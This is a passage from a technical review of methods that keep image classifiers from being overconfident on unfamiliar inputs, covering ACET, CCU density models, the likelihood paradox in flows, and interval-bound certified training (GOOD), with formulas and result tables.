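| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% / 8.87% / 8.44% | 100.0% / 98.5% / 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% / 32.74% / 32.24% | 100.0% / 98.5% / 1.3% |

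On MNIST, ACET misclassified about 15 more of the 10,000 test digits than ordinary training did, and CEDA about 23 more. On CIFAR-100, the error rose by 0.27 percentage points with ACET and by 0.77 with CEDA. On CIFAR-10, the error fell slightly with ACET. Differences this small could partly be chance variation between training runs.

On MNIST, CEDA resisted the attack even better than ACET, which is surprising because CEDA has no protection against attacks. The attack may have been too weak. Bitterwolf and colleagues later attacked MNIST classifiers both directly and by starting from images that had worked against other classifiers. Without those starting images, CEDA looked much more robust than it was.

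ACET also lowered confidence on adversarially altered versions of familiar test images, which Hein and colleagues had not fully expected. When they attacked CIFAR-10 test images with a radius of 0.1, confidence on the altered images averaged 63.3% with ACET and 100% without it. However, the AUC for telling the altered images from ordinary ones was only 51.2% with ACET, about the same as guessing.

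### Scaling noise until the classifier is sure

An ACET classifier is still a ReLU network, so the theorem applies to it. To see whether the training at least delays the rise in confidence, Hein and colleagues multiplied all pixel values of random noise images by a growing factor, as in the theorem's construction, and recorded the smallest factor at which the confidence reached 99.9%.

Most of the scaled inputs are no longer images, because they contain values above 1. Hein and colleagues therefore also projected each scaled input back into the valid image range by setting every value above 1 to 1, and counted how often the confidence was still above 95%.

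| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Overconfident after projection, ordinary | Overconfident after projection, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

ACET raised the median factor enormously on MNIST and more than fivefold on CIFAR-10, but made no difference on CIFAR-100. Every median is finite, as the theorem predicts, and Hein and colleagues conclude that even training aimed directly at high confidence far from the training data cannot prevent it.

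The projected inputs are the more relevant test for image classifiers. ACET did much better on them than expected from its scaling factors, except on SVHN, where half of the projected inputs still got more than 95% confidence.

A value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and then multiplied by 49.8 stays below 1 only about 2% of the time. After projection, a typical SVHN example is therefore almost entirely white, with a few darker specks.

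ACET's training noise contains nothing like these nearly white images. Each blurred noise image has large grey and dark areas, and a change of at most 0.3 cannot turn those white. The nearly white images therefore lie outside the balls that ACET searched, so low confidence on them depended on how well the training generalized. It generalized well on CIFAR-10 and badly on SVHN.

### The choice of outliers and ball

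Meinke and Hein retrained two variants of ACET, one that searched around tiny images and another, ACET2, that searched around uniform noise in an ℓ∞-ball of radius 0.3. ACET2 was closer to the 2018 method. They then attacked both variants, starting from 200 uniform noise images per dataset. An attack succeeded if it found an image on which the classifier's confidence was higher than its median confidence on familiar test images.

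On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in 64.5% of cases against ACET2 and in none against the variant trained on tiny images, even though ACET2 had trained on the kind of noise from which the attacks started. The gap was wider on SVHN (95.5% versus 3.0%) and CIFAR-100 (96.5% versus 3.5%). On MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures, the attack never succeeded against either.

Meinke and Hein attribute ACET2's failure to the shape of the region their attack searched, which was an ellipsoid rather than an ℓ∞-ball. The attack measured distance relative to how much the training images vary, so a change counts as small if it goes in a direction in which those images differ a lot. This stretches the ellipsoid along those directions. For photographs, these are mostly smooth changes over large areas, such as brightening half of the picture, so an attack can change many pixel values by much more than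 0.3. The ellipsoids were also large and overlapped little with the balls used to train ACET2.

This explains why ACET2 failed but does not fully explain why the other variant succeeded. The greater variety of the tiny images may have helped, but the comparison does not isolate that effect. Training on real outliers alone was not enough, since outlier exposure also used tiny images, without a search, and the attack succeeded against it every time on all five datasets.

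On unattacked images, the variant trained on tiny images usually did better than ACET2. Its CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUC of 93.7% against house numbers, compared with 82.8% for ACET2. For the CIFAR-100 classifiers, ACET2 did better, with 84.6% compared with 73.9%.

The search can also cancel the benefit of real outliers on near OOD inputs. In the same experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUC of 87.3% against CIFAR-100 images. Outlier exposure raised this to 95.3%, but ACET with tiny images reached only 86.9%. Using noise avoids this risk because a ball around a photograph is more likely than a ball around noise to contain something that resembles a training class.

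Bitterwolf and colleagues later trained all three methods on tiny images, with a radius of only 0.01 for CIFAR-10. They also gave ACET the penalty from outlier exposure, which worked better than the original one. Their results on two OOD test sets show how much the search adds and what it costs:

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy | CIFAR-100: AUC / adversarial AUC | House numbers: AUC / adversarial AUC |
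|---|---|---|---|
| CEDA | 88.6% | 91.8% / 31.9% | 97.9% / 25.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% / 11.0% | 97.6% / 3.7% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% / 74.5% | 96.6% / 88.0% |

With this small ball, ACET kept most of the gain from real outliers, including on near OOD images. Compared with outlier exposure, its AUC on CIFAR-100 was 1.7 points lower and its accuracy was 1.4 points lower, but its adversarial AUC was more than 60 points higher.

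### Measured robustness without a certificate

The guaranteed AUC was 0 for all three methods on every OOD test set, including uniform noise. For ACET, this is partly because training lowers the confidence on the images that the search finds, but another image in the same ball may have higher confidence.

Using more steps and more starting points makes such an oversight less likely but doesn't rule it out. Hein and colleagues noticed that attacks on noise for their CIFAR-100 classifiers either raised the confidence to 100% or did not raise it at all, and that they rarely succeeded against ACET. When an attack makes no progress, the ball may contain no confident image, or the confidence may just be flat around the starting point.

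Bitterwolf and colleagues ran their own tests of ACET and other methods with 500 attack steps, five restarts and attacks transferred from other classifiers. They still warn that some of the adversarial AUCs may be too high. Many defences for in-distribution inputs had looked robust until someone built a better attack, and ACET's training does not rule out the same outcome for OOD inputs.

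## Density models that force uncertainty far away, 2019 to 2020

ACET has no proof that confidence is low anywhere, and an ACET classifier's confidence still approaches 100% far enough from the data. At ICLR 2020, Meinke and Hein presented Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), which addresses both problems. It keeps an ordinary ReLU classifier and adds two simple density models, one for familiar images and one for training outliers. When an input fits the outlier model much better, CCU pulls all class probabilities towards 1/K.

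Hein and colleagues left a question open after their RBF theorem. CCU resolves it by placing a model very similar to an RBF network on top of the neural network.

### Mixing the softmax with the uniform distribution

CCU uses the split of the class probability that weighs the classifier's prediction against the uniform distribution by p(in|x), the probability that the input is in-distribution. The softmax supplies the prediction, but p(in|x) has to come from somewhere else. Bayes' rule expresses it through two densities. Let p(x|in) be the density of familiar images at x, p(x|out) the density of outliers, and λ = p(out)/p(in) how common outliers are relative to familiar images. Then p(in|x) is the weight

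w(x) = p(x|in) / (p(x|in) + λ p(x|out)).

Writing s_y(x) for the softmax probability of class y, the output of CCU is

p(y|x) = w(x) s_y(x) + (1 − w(x))/K.

The predicted class is always the one the softmax would have chosen. For any two classes y and m, the difference between their probabilities is w(x)(s_y(x) − s_m(x)). Since w(x) is positive and the same for every class, the order of the classes cannot change. For example, with a weight of 0.01, the animal classifier's softmax probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% for cat, dog and horse become 33.9%, 33.0% and 33.0%, and "cat" is still slightly ahead. A badly fitted density model can therefore make the confidence in a correct prediction far too low, but it cannot change the predicted label.

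In 2021, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein reused this formula with a certified detector in place of the densities.

### Two sets of Gaussians

Both density models are Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell-shaped bumps:

p(x|in) = Σ_j α_j exp(−d(x, μ_j)² / 2σ_j²),

p(x|out) = Σ_l β_l exp(−d(x, ν_l)² / 2θ_l²).

The bumps have centres μ_j and ν_l and widths σ_j and θ_l. The widths determine the heights α_j and β_l, because each density must integrate to 1. Meinke and Hein used 100 bumps for each model and took the outliers from the tiny images.

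They did not measure d as the ordinary distance between pixel values, which is a poor guide to how different two images are. They used

d(x, y) = ‖C^(−1/2)(x − y)‖,

where C is the covariance matrix of the training images after random cropping and mirroring. Multiplying by C^(−1/2) divides a step in each direction by the standard deviation of the training images in that direction. This distance defines the ellipsoids in which Meinke and Hein attacked ACET2, so a smooth change over a large area is a short step and fine speckle of the same numerical size is a long one. In some directions the variance is practically zero, which would make distances explode. Meinke and Hein therefore raised every variance below a millionth of the largest one to that level, so a step in the flattest direction can count up to 1,000 times as much as an equal step in the most variable one.

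The guarantee requires every outlier Gaussian to be wider than every in-distribution Gaussian, so that far from the data the in-distribution density decays faster and w(x) goes to zero. If the outlier Gaussians were narrower, w(x) would instead approach 1 far from the data, and the output would be the raw softmax again, which is certain there in almost every direction. Equal widths also fail, because the logarithm of the density ratio between two Gaussians of equal width is linear in x, so it grows without limit in half of all directions.

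### Training everything together

Meinke and Hein fit the classifier and both density models at once, by maximizing the likelihood of all the training data. With n familiar images x_i, their labels y_i and N outliers z_j, training maximizes

(1/n) Σ_i log p(y_i|x_i) + (λ/N) Σ_j (1/K) Σ_m log p(m|z_j) + (1/n) Σ_i log p(x_i) + (λ/N) Σ_j log p(z_j),

where p(x) = (p(x|in) + λ p(x|out)) / (1 + λ). The first sum rewards correct classes on familiar images, and the second rewards uniform probabilities on outliers. The remaining two fit the densities. Without the density terms, and with the plain softmax in place of the mixture, this is the objective of outlier exposure.

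But the mixture changes which outliers the network learns from. If w(z) is close to zero for an outlier z, the class probabilities are already near 1/K, and changing the logits would barely affect them. The network therefore learns mostly from outliers that the density models misclassify as familiar images.

In principle, λ should reflect how harmful overconfidence is, but Meinke and Hein set it to 1. They used a very small learning rate for the Gaussians because the density terms are much larger than the classification terms. The objective doesn't keep the outlier Gaussians wide, so after every training step Meinke and Hein raised any outlier width below twice the largest in-distribution width to that minimum.

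### How far is far enough

The main theorem gives a distance from the training data beyond which the confidence must be close to 1/K. For an input z, it uses the following quantities:

- x*, the training image nearest to z
- μ and σ, the centre and width of the in-distribution Gaussian with the smallest d(z, μ_j)/σ_j
- ν, θ and β, the centre, width and height of the outlier Gaussian with the highest density at z
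- D = d(μ, ν), the distance between the two centres
- Δ = θ²/σ² − 1, which measures how much wider the outlier Gaussian is
- A, the sum of all the α_j.

Suppose that every outlier Gaussian is wider than every in-distribution one, and that

d(z, x*) ≥ d(x*, μ) + D(2/Δ + 1/√Δ) + θ √((2/Δ) log((K − 1)A / (ελβ))).

Then every class probability at z is at most (1 + ε)/K. As z moves away without limit, all of them tend to 1/K.

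Meinke and Hein's printed formula has 1/Δ under the root instead of 2/Δ. Solving the inequality in their proof gives 2/Δ, which the example below requires. The slip doesn't affect the limit or the bound for balls, which their experiments rely on.

The proof needs no knowledge of the classifier, because it replaces the softmax probability with its largest possible value, 1. Write q for the density ratio p(z|in)/p(z|out). Then

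p(y|z) ≤ (q + λ/K) / (q + λ) = (1/K)(1 + (K − 1)q/(q + λ)) ≤ (1/K)(1 + (K − 1)q/λ).

It is therefore enough to show that q is at most ελ/(K − 1).

In the numerator of q, no exponential is larger than the one for μ, so the sum is at most A exp(−d(z, μ)²/2σ²). The denominator is at least as large as any one of its terms, including the one for ν. Together,

q ≤ (A/β) exp(−d(z, μ)²/2σ² + d(z, ν)²/2θ²).

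Let r = d(z, μ). By the triangle inequality, d(z, ν) is at most r + D, so the exponent is at most

−Δr²/2θ² + rD/θ² + D²/2θ².

Because Δ is positive, the negative r² term outweighs the other two as r grows, and q shrinks to zero. Solving the quadratic inequality for r gives the last two terms of the required distance. The term d(x*, μ) converts a distance from the Gaussian's centre into a distance from the nearest training image.

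With outlier widths at least twice the in-distribution widths, Δ is at least 3, so the term containing D never exceeds 1.25 D.

### One Gaussian of each kind

The simplest case has a single in-distribution Gaussian of width 1 and a single outlier Gaussian of width 2, both centred on zero, with ten classes and λ = 1. In one dimension, the narrower Gaussian is twice as high at the centre, and the density ratio at distance r is

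q = 2 exp(−3r²/8).

At the centre, q is 2 and the weight w is 2/3, so the confidence is at most 2/3 + 1/30, or 70%. The bound falls to 15.8% at distance 3 and to 10.02% at distance 5.

For ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees a confidence of at most 10.1%. If the only training point is at zero, this bound requires a distance of 4.47. The printed formula gives 3.16, but at that distance a classifier with a softmax confidence of 100% still has a confidence of 14.1%.

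In d dimensions, the narrower Gaussian is 2^d times as high at the centre, so q = 2^d exp(−3r²/8). The two densities are equal at a radius of about 1.36√d, which is between the radius of a typical sample from the in-distribution Gaussian (about √d) and that of a typical outlier (about 2√d). The table gives the radius at which the confidence bound drops to each level.

| Dimensions | Typical in-distribution radius | Bound 99.9% | Bound 55% (densities equal) | Bound 10.1% |
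|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | never this high | 1.36 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.59 | 4.30 | 6.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.91 | 13.60 | 14.25 |
| 3,072 | 55.4 | 75.23 | 75.35 | 75.47 |

In 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, the bound falls from nearly 100% to nearly 10% while the radius grows by 0.3%. λ hardly matters here, since making outliers a thousand times more common would move the crossing only from 75.35 to 75.23. CCU therefore returns the softmax almost unchanged below this narrow range of radii and almost exactly 1/K for every class above it.

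A real CCU model has 100 Gaussians of each kind with learned widths, so its boundary is less regular. But it uses the same exponentials, so intermediate weights are probably rare there too.

### A bound for a whole ball

The second guarantee covers every input within some distance R of a point x₀, where distance again means d. If x stays in this ball, it can come no closer to μ_j than d(x₀, μ_j) − R, or zero if that is negative, and it can get no further from ν_l than d(x₀, ν_l) + R. The density ratio anywhere in the ball is therefore at most

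b = Σ_j α_j exp(−max{d(x₀, μ_j) − R, 0}² / 2σ_j²) / Σ_l β_l exp(−(d(x₀, ν_l) + R)² / 2θ_l²),

and the confidence is at most

(1/K)(1 + Kb/λ) / (1 + b/λ).

The bound takes little computation, since it needs only the distances from x₀ to 200 centres. It is usually loose, because no single point of the ball is both nearest to the in-distribution centres and furthest from the outlier centres. In the one-dimensional example, the bound for a ball of radius 1 around the point 6 is 10.3%, while the highest confidence in the ball is 10.02%.

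To certify a given confidence level, one uses bisection to find the largest R that still satisfies it, which works because b grows with R. With ten classes and λ = 1, keeping the confidence at or below 11% requires b to be at most 0.0112, so the in-distribution density must stay below about 1% of the outlier density everywhere in the ball.

### Attacking certified noise

Meinke and Hein tested the ball guarantee with the noise attacks they used to compare the two ACET variants. Around each of the 200 noise images per dataset, they computed the largest ball on which CCU's certified confidence was at most 1.1/K, which is 11% for ten classes and 1.1% for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They then attacked CCU and the other classifiers within these balls, searching the valid images for the highest confidence with 500 steps and 50 random starts. An attack again succeeded if it exceeded the classifier's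 median confidence on familiar test images.

| Data | Test error: plain / outlier exposure / CCU | Successful attacks: plain / outlier exposure / CCU | Test images on which CCU's confidence is below 1.1/K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5% / 0.7% / 0.6% | 100% / 100% / 0% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 4.8% / 5.7% / 4.9% | 100% / 100% / 0% | 0% |
| SVHN | 2.9% / 4.1% / 3.0% | 100% / 100% / 0% | 0.08% |
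| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% / 4.7% / 5.8% | 100% / 100% / 0% | 5.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% / 24.7% / 25.9% | 100% / 100% / 0% | 1.30% |

The plain CIFAR-10 classifier separated unaltered uniform noise from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUC of 96.8%, and outlier exposure reached 98.8%. The attack reduced both AUCs to 0%. It also succeeded every time against an ensemble of five networks, on all five datasets.

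CCU's zeros were guaranteed in advance, and the comparison favored CCU. Some of these balls were so large that the attack ended quite far from the original noise. But Meinke and Hein checked that none of the balls contained a training or test image, for which low confidence would have been a mistake, so the other classifiers' failures are real.

The certified level of 11% is close to the minimum, but on CIFAR-10 CCU gives even lower confidence to 529 of the 10,000 test images, which it should recognize. The lowest is 10.01%. CCU apparently treated these images as out-of-distribution. If the confidence on every attacked noise image reached the certified 11%, those 529 images would rank below the noise and the AUC would be 94.71%. This is the guaranteed minimum AUC for these balls, compared with 98.70% for CIFAR-100 and 99.92% for SVHN. The attacks never raised the confidence that high, and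 the measured AUC was 100% on all five datasets.

CCU roughly preserved test accuracy on four of the datasets, but on CIFAR-100 the test error rose by 2.6 percentage points, although Meinke and Hein describe the method as having no loss in accuracy. The mixture formula never changes the predicted class, so the extra errors must come from the training. Outlier exposure, which trains on the same outliers, lost 1.4 points of accuracy.

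On unaltered OOD images, CCU performs about as well as outlier exposure. Its CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUC of 98.2% against house numbers and 94.2% against CIFAR-100, compared with 98.8% and 95.3% for outlier exposure. CCU was clearly worse at distinguishing digits from handwritten letters, at 92.0% compared with 95.8%. It did better on smoothed noise with the CIFAR-100 classifier, at 94.6% compared with 86.9%. The density models thus seem to help against noise but not on images that resemble the training task.

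### No useful certificate near real images

Bitterwolf and colleagues retrained CCU with their own network architecture and tested it on ℓ∞-balls. They found the certificates vacuous in this setting. These are their results for CIFAR-10 classifiers with ε = 0.01:

| OOD images | AUC: outlier exposure / CCU | Adversarial AUC: outlier exposure / CCU | Guaranteed AUC: CCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 92.4% / 93.0% | 11.0% / 23.3% | 0% |
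| House numbers | 97.6% / 97.1% | 3.7% / 14.8% | 0% |
| Classrooms | 98.9% / 99.3% | 20.0% / 38.2% | 0% |
| Uniform noise | 98.7% / 100% | 75.7% / 100% | 0% |

The attack never reduced CCU's performance on uniform noise, yet the guaranteed AUC is still zero because of the shape of the regions CCU certifies. These are balls in the distance d, which are ellipsoids in pixel space, up to 1,000 times thinner in some directions than in others. An ℓ∞-ball is a cube, and certifying it requires an ellipsoid that contains it. That ellipsoid must be thick enough for the cube even in its thinnest direction, which makes it very large in the others.

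The number of pixels makes this worse, since in 3,072 dimensions the corners of a cube with ε = 0.01 are 0.55 from its centre. The resulting upper bounds on CCU's confidence on noise were higher than its confidence on any familiar test image, so they could not be used to separate noise from familiar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues stress that, for noise, this reflects a mismatch between two ways of measuring change, not a weakness of the classifier.

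CCU itself can be overconfident near real images from outside its training data. Its adversarial AUC on house numbers is 14.8%, so changing each pixel value by at most 0.01 usually makes it more confident on them than on CIFAR-10 photographs. Where this happens, no valid proof could certify low confidence, whatever the shape of the region. CCU also became overconfident near the chimpanzee photograph on which one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' own classifiers has a certificate. For digits, with ε = 0.3, CCU's adversarial AUC on handwritten letters was 3.1%, compared with 50.9% for outlier exposure.

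The switch in the Gaussian example suggests why. A photograph of an unfamiliar object varies in much the same directions as the training photographs, so the in-distribution density is probably high and the weight close to 1. CCU then returns the softmax of a network trained much as in outlier exposure, which has the same weakness to attack. The guarantee is sound, but it covers only inputs that are far from the training data in the distance d, and most images of interest are not that far away.

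### Why not use a better density model?

Two hundred Gaussian bumps describe the set of all photographs only crudely. By 2018, researchers had far more powerful density models, including ones that generate convincing images. Meinke and Hein rejected these models because nobody knew how to control their behavior far from the data, and because they can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

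*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that a density model can assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. Most of the experiments used Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network that turns images into Gaussian noise, which allows the exact density of any image to be computed. The paper reports densities in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 had 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and only 2.39 on house numbers. Over 3,072 pixel values, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had a density about 2^3,300 times higher than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

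The same happened with a flow trained on clothing and tested on digits, and with PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders. The effect depends on which dataset the model is trained on, since a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

A common explanation is that house numbers are simpler images. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity for a model p, familiar images with distribution P and OOD images with distribution Q:

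E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P).

KL measures how badly the model fits a distribution, and H is the entropy, which is low for simple, predictable images. For a well-fitted model, KL(P‖p) is close to zero, and the poor fit to Q raises the right-hand side. But if Q has much lower entropy than P, the right-hand side can still be negative, which means the OOD images have a higher average log-density than the familiar ones.

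Their experiments support this. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 was very poor at detecting the original images of house numbers. When Kim and Yoon added noise with a standard deviation of just over 0.01 to only the house numbers, the AUC rose to almost 100%. Noise that faint does not change what the pictures show, so the flow must have been responding largely to their smoothness.

Even a perfect fit would not solve the problem. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but almost all its samples lie near a radius of 55.4. *Machine Learning*, a review from 2025, describes the same effect in flows, where unfamiliar data can lie closer to the peak of the density than the training data do. CCU's Gaussians have this property too. In the example with one Gaussian of each kind, the weight is highest at the centre, which almost no sample comes near. A blurred average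 of many photographs could therefore easily pass CCU's density check, even if it showed nothing recognizable.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) raises a more general objection, which is that densities depend on the coordinates used to describe the data. If an invertible function f re-encodes every input x as f(x), the density at x is divided by the factor by which f stretches volume there. A suitable f can make the density constant everywhere, or reverse which of any two points has the higher density, although the re-encoded data contain the same information. Without further assumptions, a low density therefore does not make an input an anomaly.

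This objection only partly applies to CCU, because CCU uses a ratio of two densities. Re-encoding divides p(x|in) and p(x|out) by the same factor, which cancels. A ratio can also reduce the bias toward simple images if both models share it. Kim and Yoon list several papers that improved detection by comparing a flow with a second, background model. CCU with flows instead of Gaussians might therefore rate real images better than single-flow results suggest.

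The guarantee would still be lost. The proof depends on which of the two densities falls faster in every direction, which the widths determine for Gaussians. No comparable quantity is available for two flows, so either density could be higher at infinity.

Better density models have not solved the practical problem. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes deep generative models as worse at OOD detection than discriminative models.

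### Circuits and feature densities

Probabilistic circuits look like a natural compromise between Gaussians and deep generative models. A circuit combines simple distributions through layers of weighted sums and products, and it allows many probabilities to be calculated exactly. A Gaussian mixture is a circuit with a single sum. In *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*, Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) found that circuits are not robust to unfamiliar data, although many researchers had assumed they would be. They trained a circuit to classify house numbers and flagged inputs on which its class probabilities were too evenly spread. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the house numbers, this test flagged only 24% of a set of scene photographs.

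This failure has a different cause from the one in flows. The circuit computes a density for each class and divides by their sum to get class probabilities. If an image has a density of 10^−1000 under one class and 10^−1010 under each of the others, it is extremely unlikely under every class, but after the division the first class gets a probability of almost 1. CCU includes an outlier density to prevent this, because that density stays in the denominator when the in-distribution density vanishes. The result therefore does not rule out a circuit as CCU's density model.

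As another remedy, Ventola and colleagues calculated how much the circuit's output would vary if parts of it were randomly switched off. This raised a score for detecting scene photographs, averaged over all thresholds, from 30.3% to 81.8%, but the method gives no upper bound on the confidence for any input.

*Density-Softmax* (2023) comes with a theorem. The method estimates a density for the features z that a network computes from the image, and multiplies the logits by that density before applying the softmax. As the features move ever farther from those of the training data, the density goes to zero. If the density falls faster than the logits grow, all the logits shrink to zero and each of the K classes gets probability 1/K. The method needs no outlier density.

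However, this theorem measures distance between features, which the network computes from the images. If the network maps a photograph of a car to the same features as one of a cat, the density is as high as for the cat and does not lower the confidence. CCU's theorem avoids this problem by measuring distance between the images themselves, but for the same reason its Gaussians capture little of what the images show.

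## Certified low confidence around outlier images, 2020

ACET's attack can miss a confident image in the ball around an outlier. At NeurIPS 2020, Bitterwolf and colleagues presented Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD), a method that calculates an upper bound on the confidence throughout the ball and lowers that bound during training. This gave certificates for ℓ∞-balls around real images, where CCU's guaranteed AUC was 0.

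### Passing intervals through a network

The calculation, interval bound propagation (IBP), starts from the range of each pixel value and finds a range for every unit, one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues had used it in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) to train classifiers whose labels for familiar images provably stay the same when the images change slightly.

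A unit's weighted sum is highest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. It is lowest in the opposite case. Let U_i and L_i be the upper and lower limits of the units in layer i. Let W⁺ be the layer's weight matrix with the negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the same matrix with the positive entries set to zero. In the form that Meinke and colleagues use, the limits of the next layer are

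U_i = max(0, W⁺U_{i−1} + W⁻L_{i−1} + b),

L_i = max(0, W⁺L_{i−1} + W⁻U_{i−1} + b).

The calculation starts with U₀ = x + ε and L₀ = x − ε. The ReLU step max(0, s) never falls as s rises, so it can be applied directly to both limits. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. For a small digit classifier, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per pass through the training data with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven attack steps.

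A network with one input and two classes shows how the method works and where it loses precision. The original input is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, so the perturbed input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The hidden units are h₁ = max(0, 2x − 0.5) and h₂ = max(0, 1 − x), and the first class's logit exceeds the second's by h₁ + h₂.

The weight in h₁ is positive, so h₁ runs from 0.3 at x = 0.4 to 0.7 at x = 0.6. The weight in h₂ is negative, so h₂ runs from 0.4 at x = 0.6 to 0.6 at x = 0.4. Adding the upper limits gives a logit difference of at most 1.3. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−difference)), which is at most 0.786.

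No input reaches that bound, because h₁ is highest at one end of the interval and h₂ at the other. Both units are on throughout the interval, so their sum is (2x − 0.5) + (1 − x) = x + 0.5. The true maximum of the difference is 1.1, and the highest confidence is 0.750. The bound of 0.786 is valid but loose, because IBP computes each unit's range separately and does not account for both units depending on the same x.

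### Why the bounds loosen with depth

At each further layer, IBP treats the incoming units as if they could vary independently, so the error builds up. Suppose the network has a second hidden layer with units u₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂) and u₂ = max(0, h₁ + 2h₂), and the logit difference is now u₂ − u₁. The x terms in h₁ + 2h₂ cancel, so u₂ is exactly 1.5 for every input in the interval, but IBP gives it a range of 1.1 to 1.9. The range for u₁ is 0.7 to 1.3, so the upper bound on the difference is 1.9 − 0.7 = 1.2.

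| Network | True logit difference | IBP range | True highest confidence | IBP bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| Two hidden layers | 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.2 | 0.646 | 0.769 |

The true range is equally wide in both networks, but the IBP range is three times too wide in the first and seven times too wide in the second.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for this loss in networks without ReLU steps. The exact half-width of the output range is |W_n ⋯ W₁|ε, where the bars replace every entry by its absolute value. IBP instead takes absolute values layer by layer and gives |W_n| ⋯ |W₁|ε, which prevents positive and negative weights from cancelling. In the network with one hidden layer, the input weights 2 and −1 add up to 1, while their absolute values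 add up to 3.

Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the exact width to the IBP width the tightness. With random starting weights, it is about 0.056 for a single hidden layer of 500 units and shrinks exponentially with depth. For six layers of weights with 500 units in every hidden layer, their formula gives a tightness below 0.0002, so IBP ranges are on average more than 5,000 times as wide as the exact ranges. In their experiments, ReLU networks followed the same trends.

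Training can remove much of the looseness in IBP bounds. Gowal and colleagues included the bounds in the training loss and compared them with the results of an exact but very slow solver. For digits with ε = 0.3, IBP certified an error rate of at most 8.21% under attack, and the solver gave 8.05%. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the figures were further apart, at 55.88% and 49.98%.

IBP training lowers accuracy because the network has to give up the cancellations that IBP cannot account for. When Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with ε = 2/255, adversarial training gave a tightness of 0.001 and an accuracy of 81.2%, while IBP training gave a tightness of 0.80 and an accuracy of 63.0%. Among networks with 3 to 13 layers, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers.

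### From logit differences to confidence

GOOD uses IBP up to the last hidden layer and then bounds the differences between logits directly, as Gowal and colleagues had done. This gives tighter bounds than bounding each logit separately. For example, suppose a unit z lies between 0 and 2, and two logits are 3z and 2.5z. Their separate ranges are 0 to 6 and 0 to 5, which would allow a difference of 6. The actual difference is 0.5z, which is at most 1.

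Let w_k be the weights of class k's logit, b_k its constant, and U and L the limits of the last hidden layer. The upper bound on f_k − f_l is then

D_kl = (w_k − w_l)⁺U + (w_k − w_l)⁻L + b_k − b_l.

The probability of class k is 1 / Σ_l exp(f_l − f_k), and each f_l − f_k is at least −D_kl. So the confidence anywhere in the ball is at most

max_k 1 / Σ_l exp(−D_kl).

This formula gives the 22.7% certificate for the chimpanzee photograph. If the nine bounds for the leading class were all equal, each would be about 0.97, so no class could lead the others by more than about 0.97 anywhere in the ball.

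The number of differences grows with the square of the number of classes. There are 100 for ten classes (counting the ten that are zero), 10,000 for CIFAR-100, and a million for ImageNet.

### A loss that training can handle

At the start of training, the bounds D_kl are so large that minimizing this formula causes numerical problems. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore replaced it with a simpler, slightly weaker bound. If D is the largest D_kl, the logarithm of the confidence is at most D − log K. In the example with nine equal bounds of 0.97, this version would certify a confidence of at most 26.4% instead of 22.7%. Both versions are lowest when all logits are equal throughout the ball, so training with either has the same goal.

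D itself can still be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss, and would drown it out. The loss for an outlier is therefore

log(D²/2 + 1).

A D of 1,000 gives a loss of only 13.1, and a D of 10 gives 3.9. For comparison, a ten-class classifier that gives every class a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3. When D is small, the loss is close to D²/2, so training continues to reduce bounds that are already low.

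As in CEDA and outlier exposure, training adds this loss, with a weight κ, to the usual cross-entropy on the training images. It computes no bounds for those images. The outliers came from 50 million tiny images and made up half of each batch of 256. The radius was 0.3 for digits, 0.03 for house numbers and 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

Even with the logarithm, switching on the full outlier loss at once made the classifiers for house numbers and CIFAR-10 collapse to uniform predictions on every input, and they never recovered. Bitterwolf and colleagues avoided this by starting from classifiers trained with CEDA and slowly raising the radius ε and the weight κ. The radius reached its full value after 204 passes through the training images and the weight after 298. Training took 900 passes in total, compared with 100 for their ACET classifiers on the same tasks.

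### Outliers that belong to the training classes

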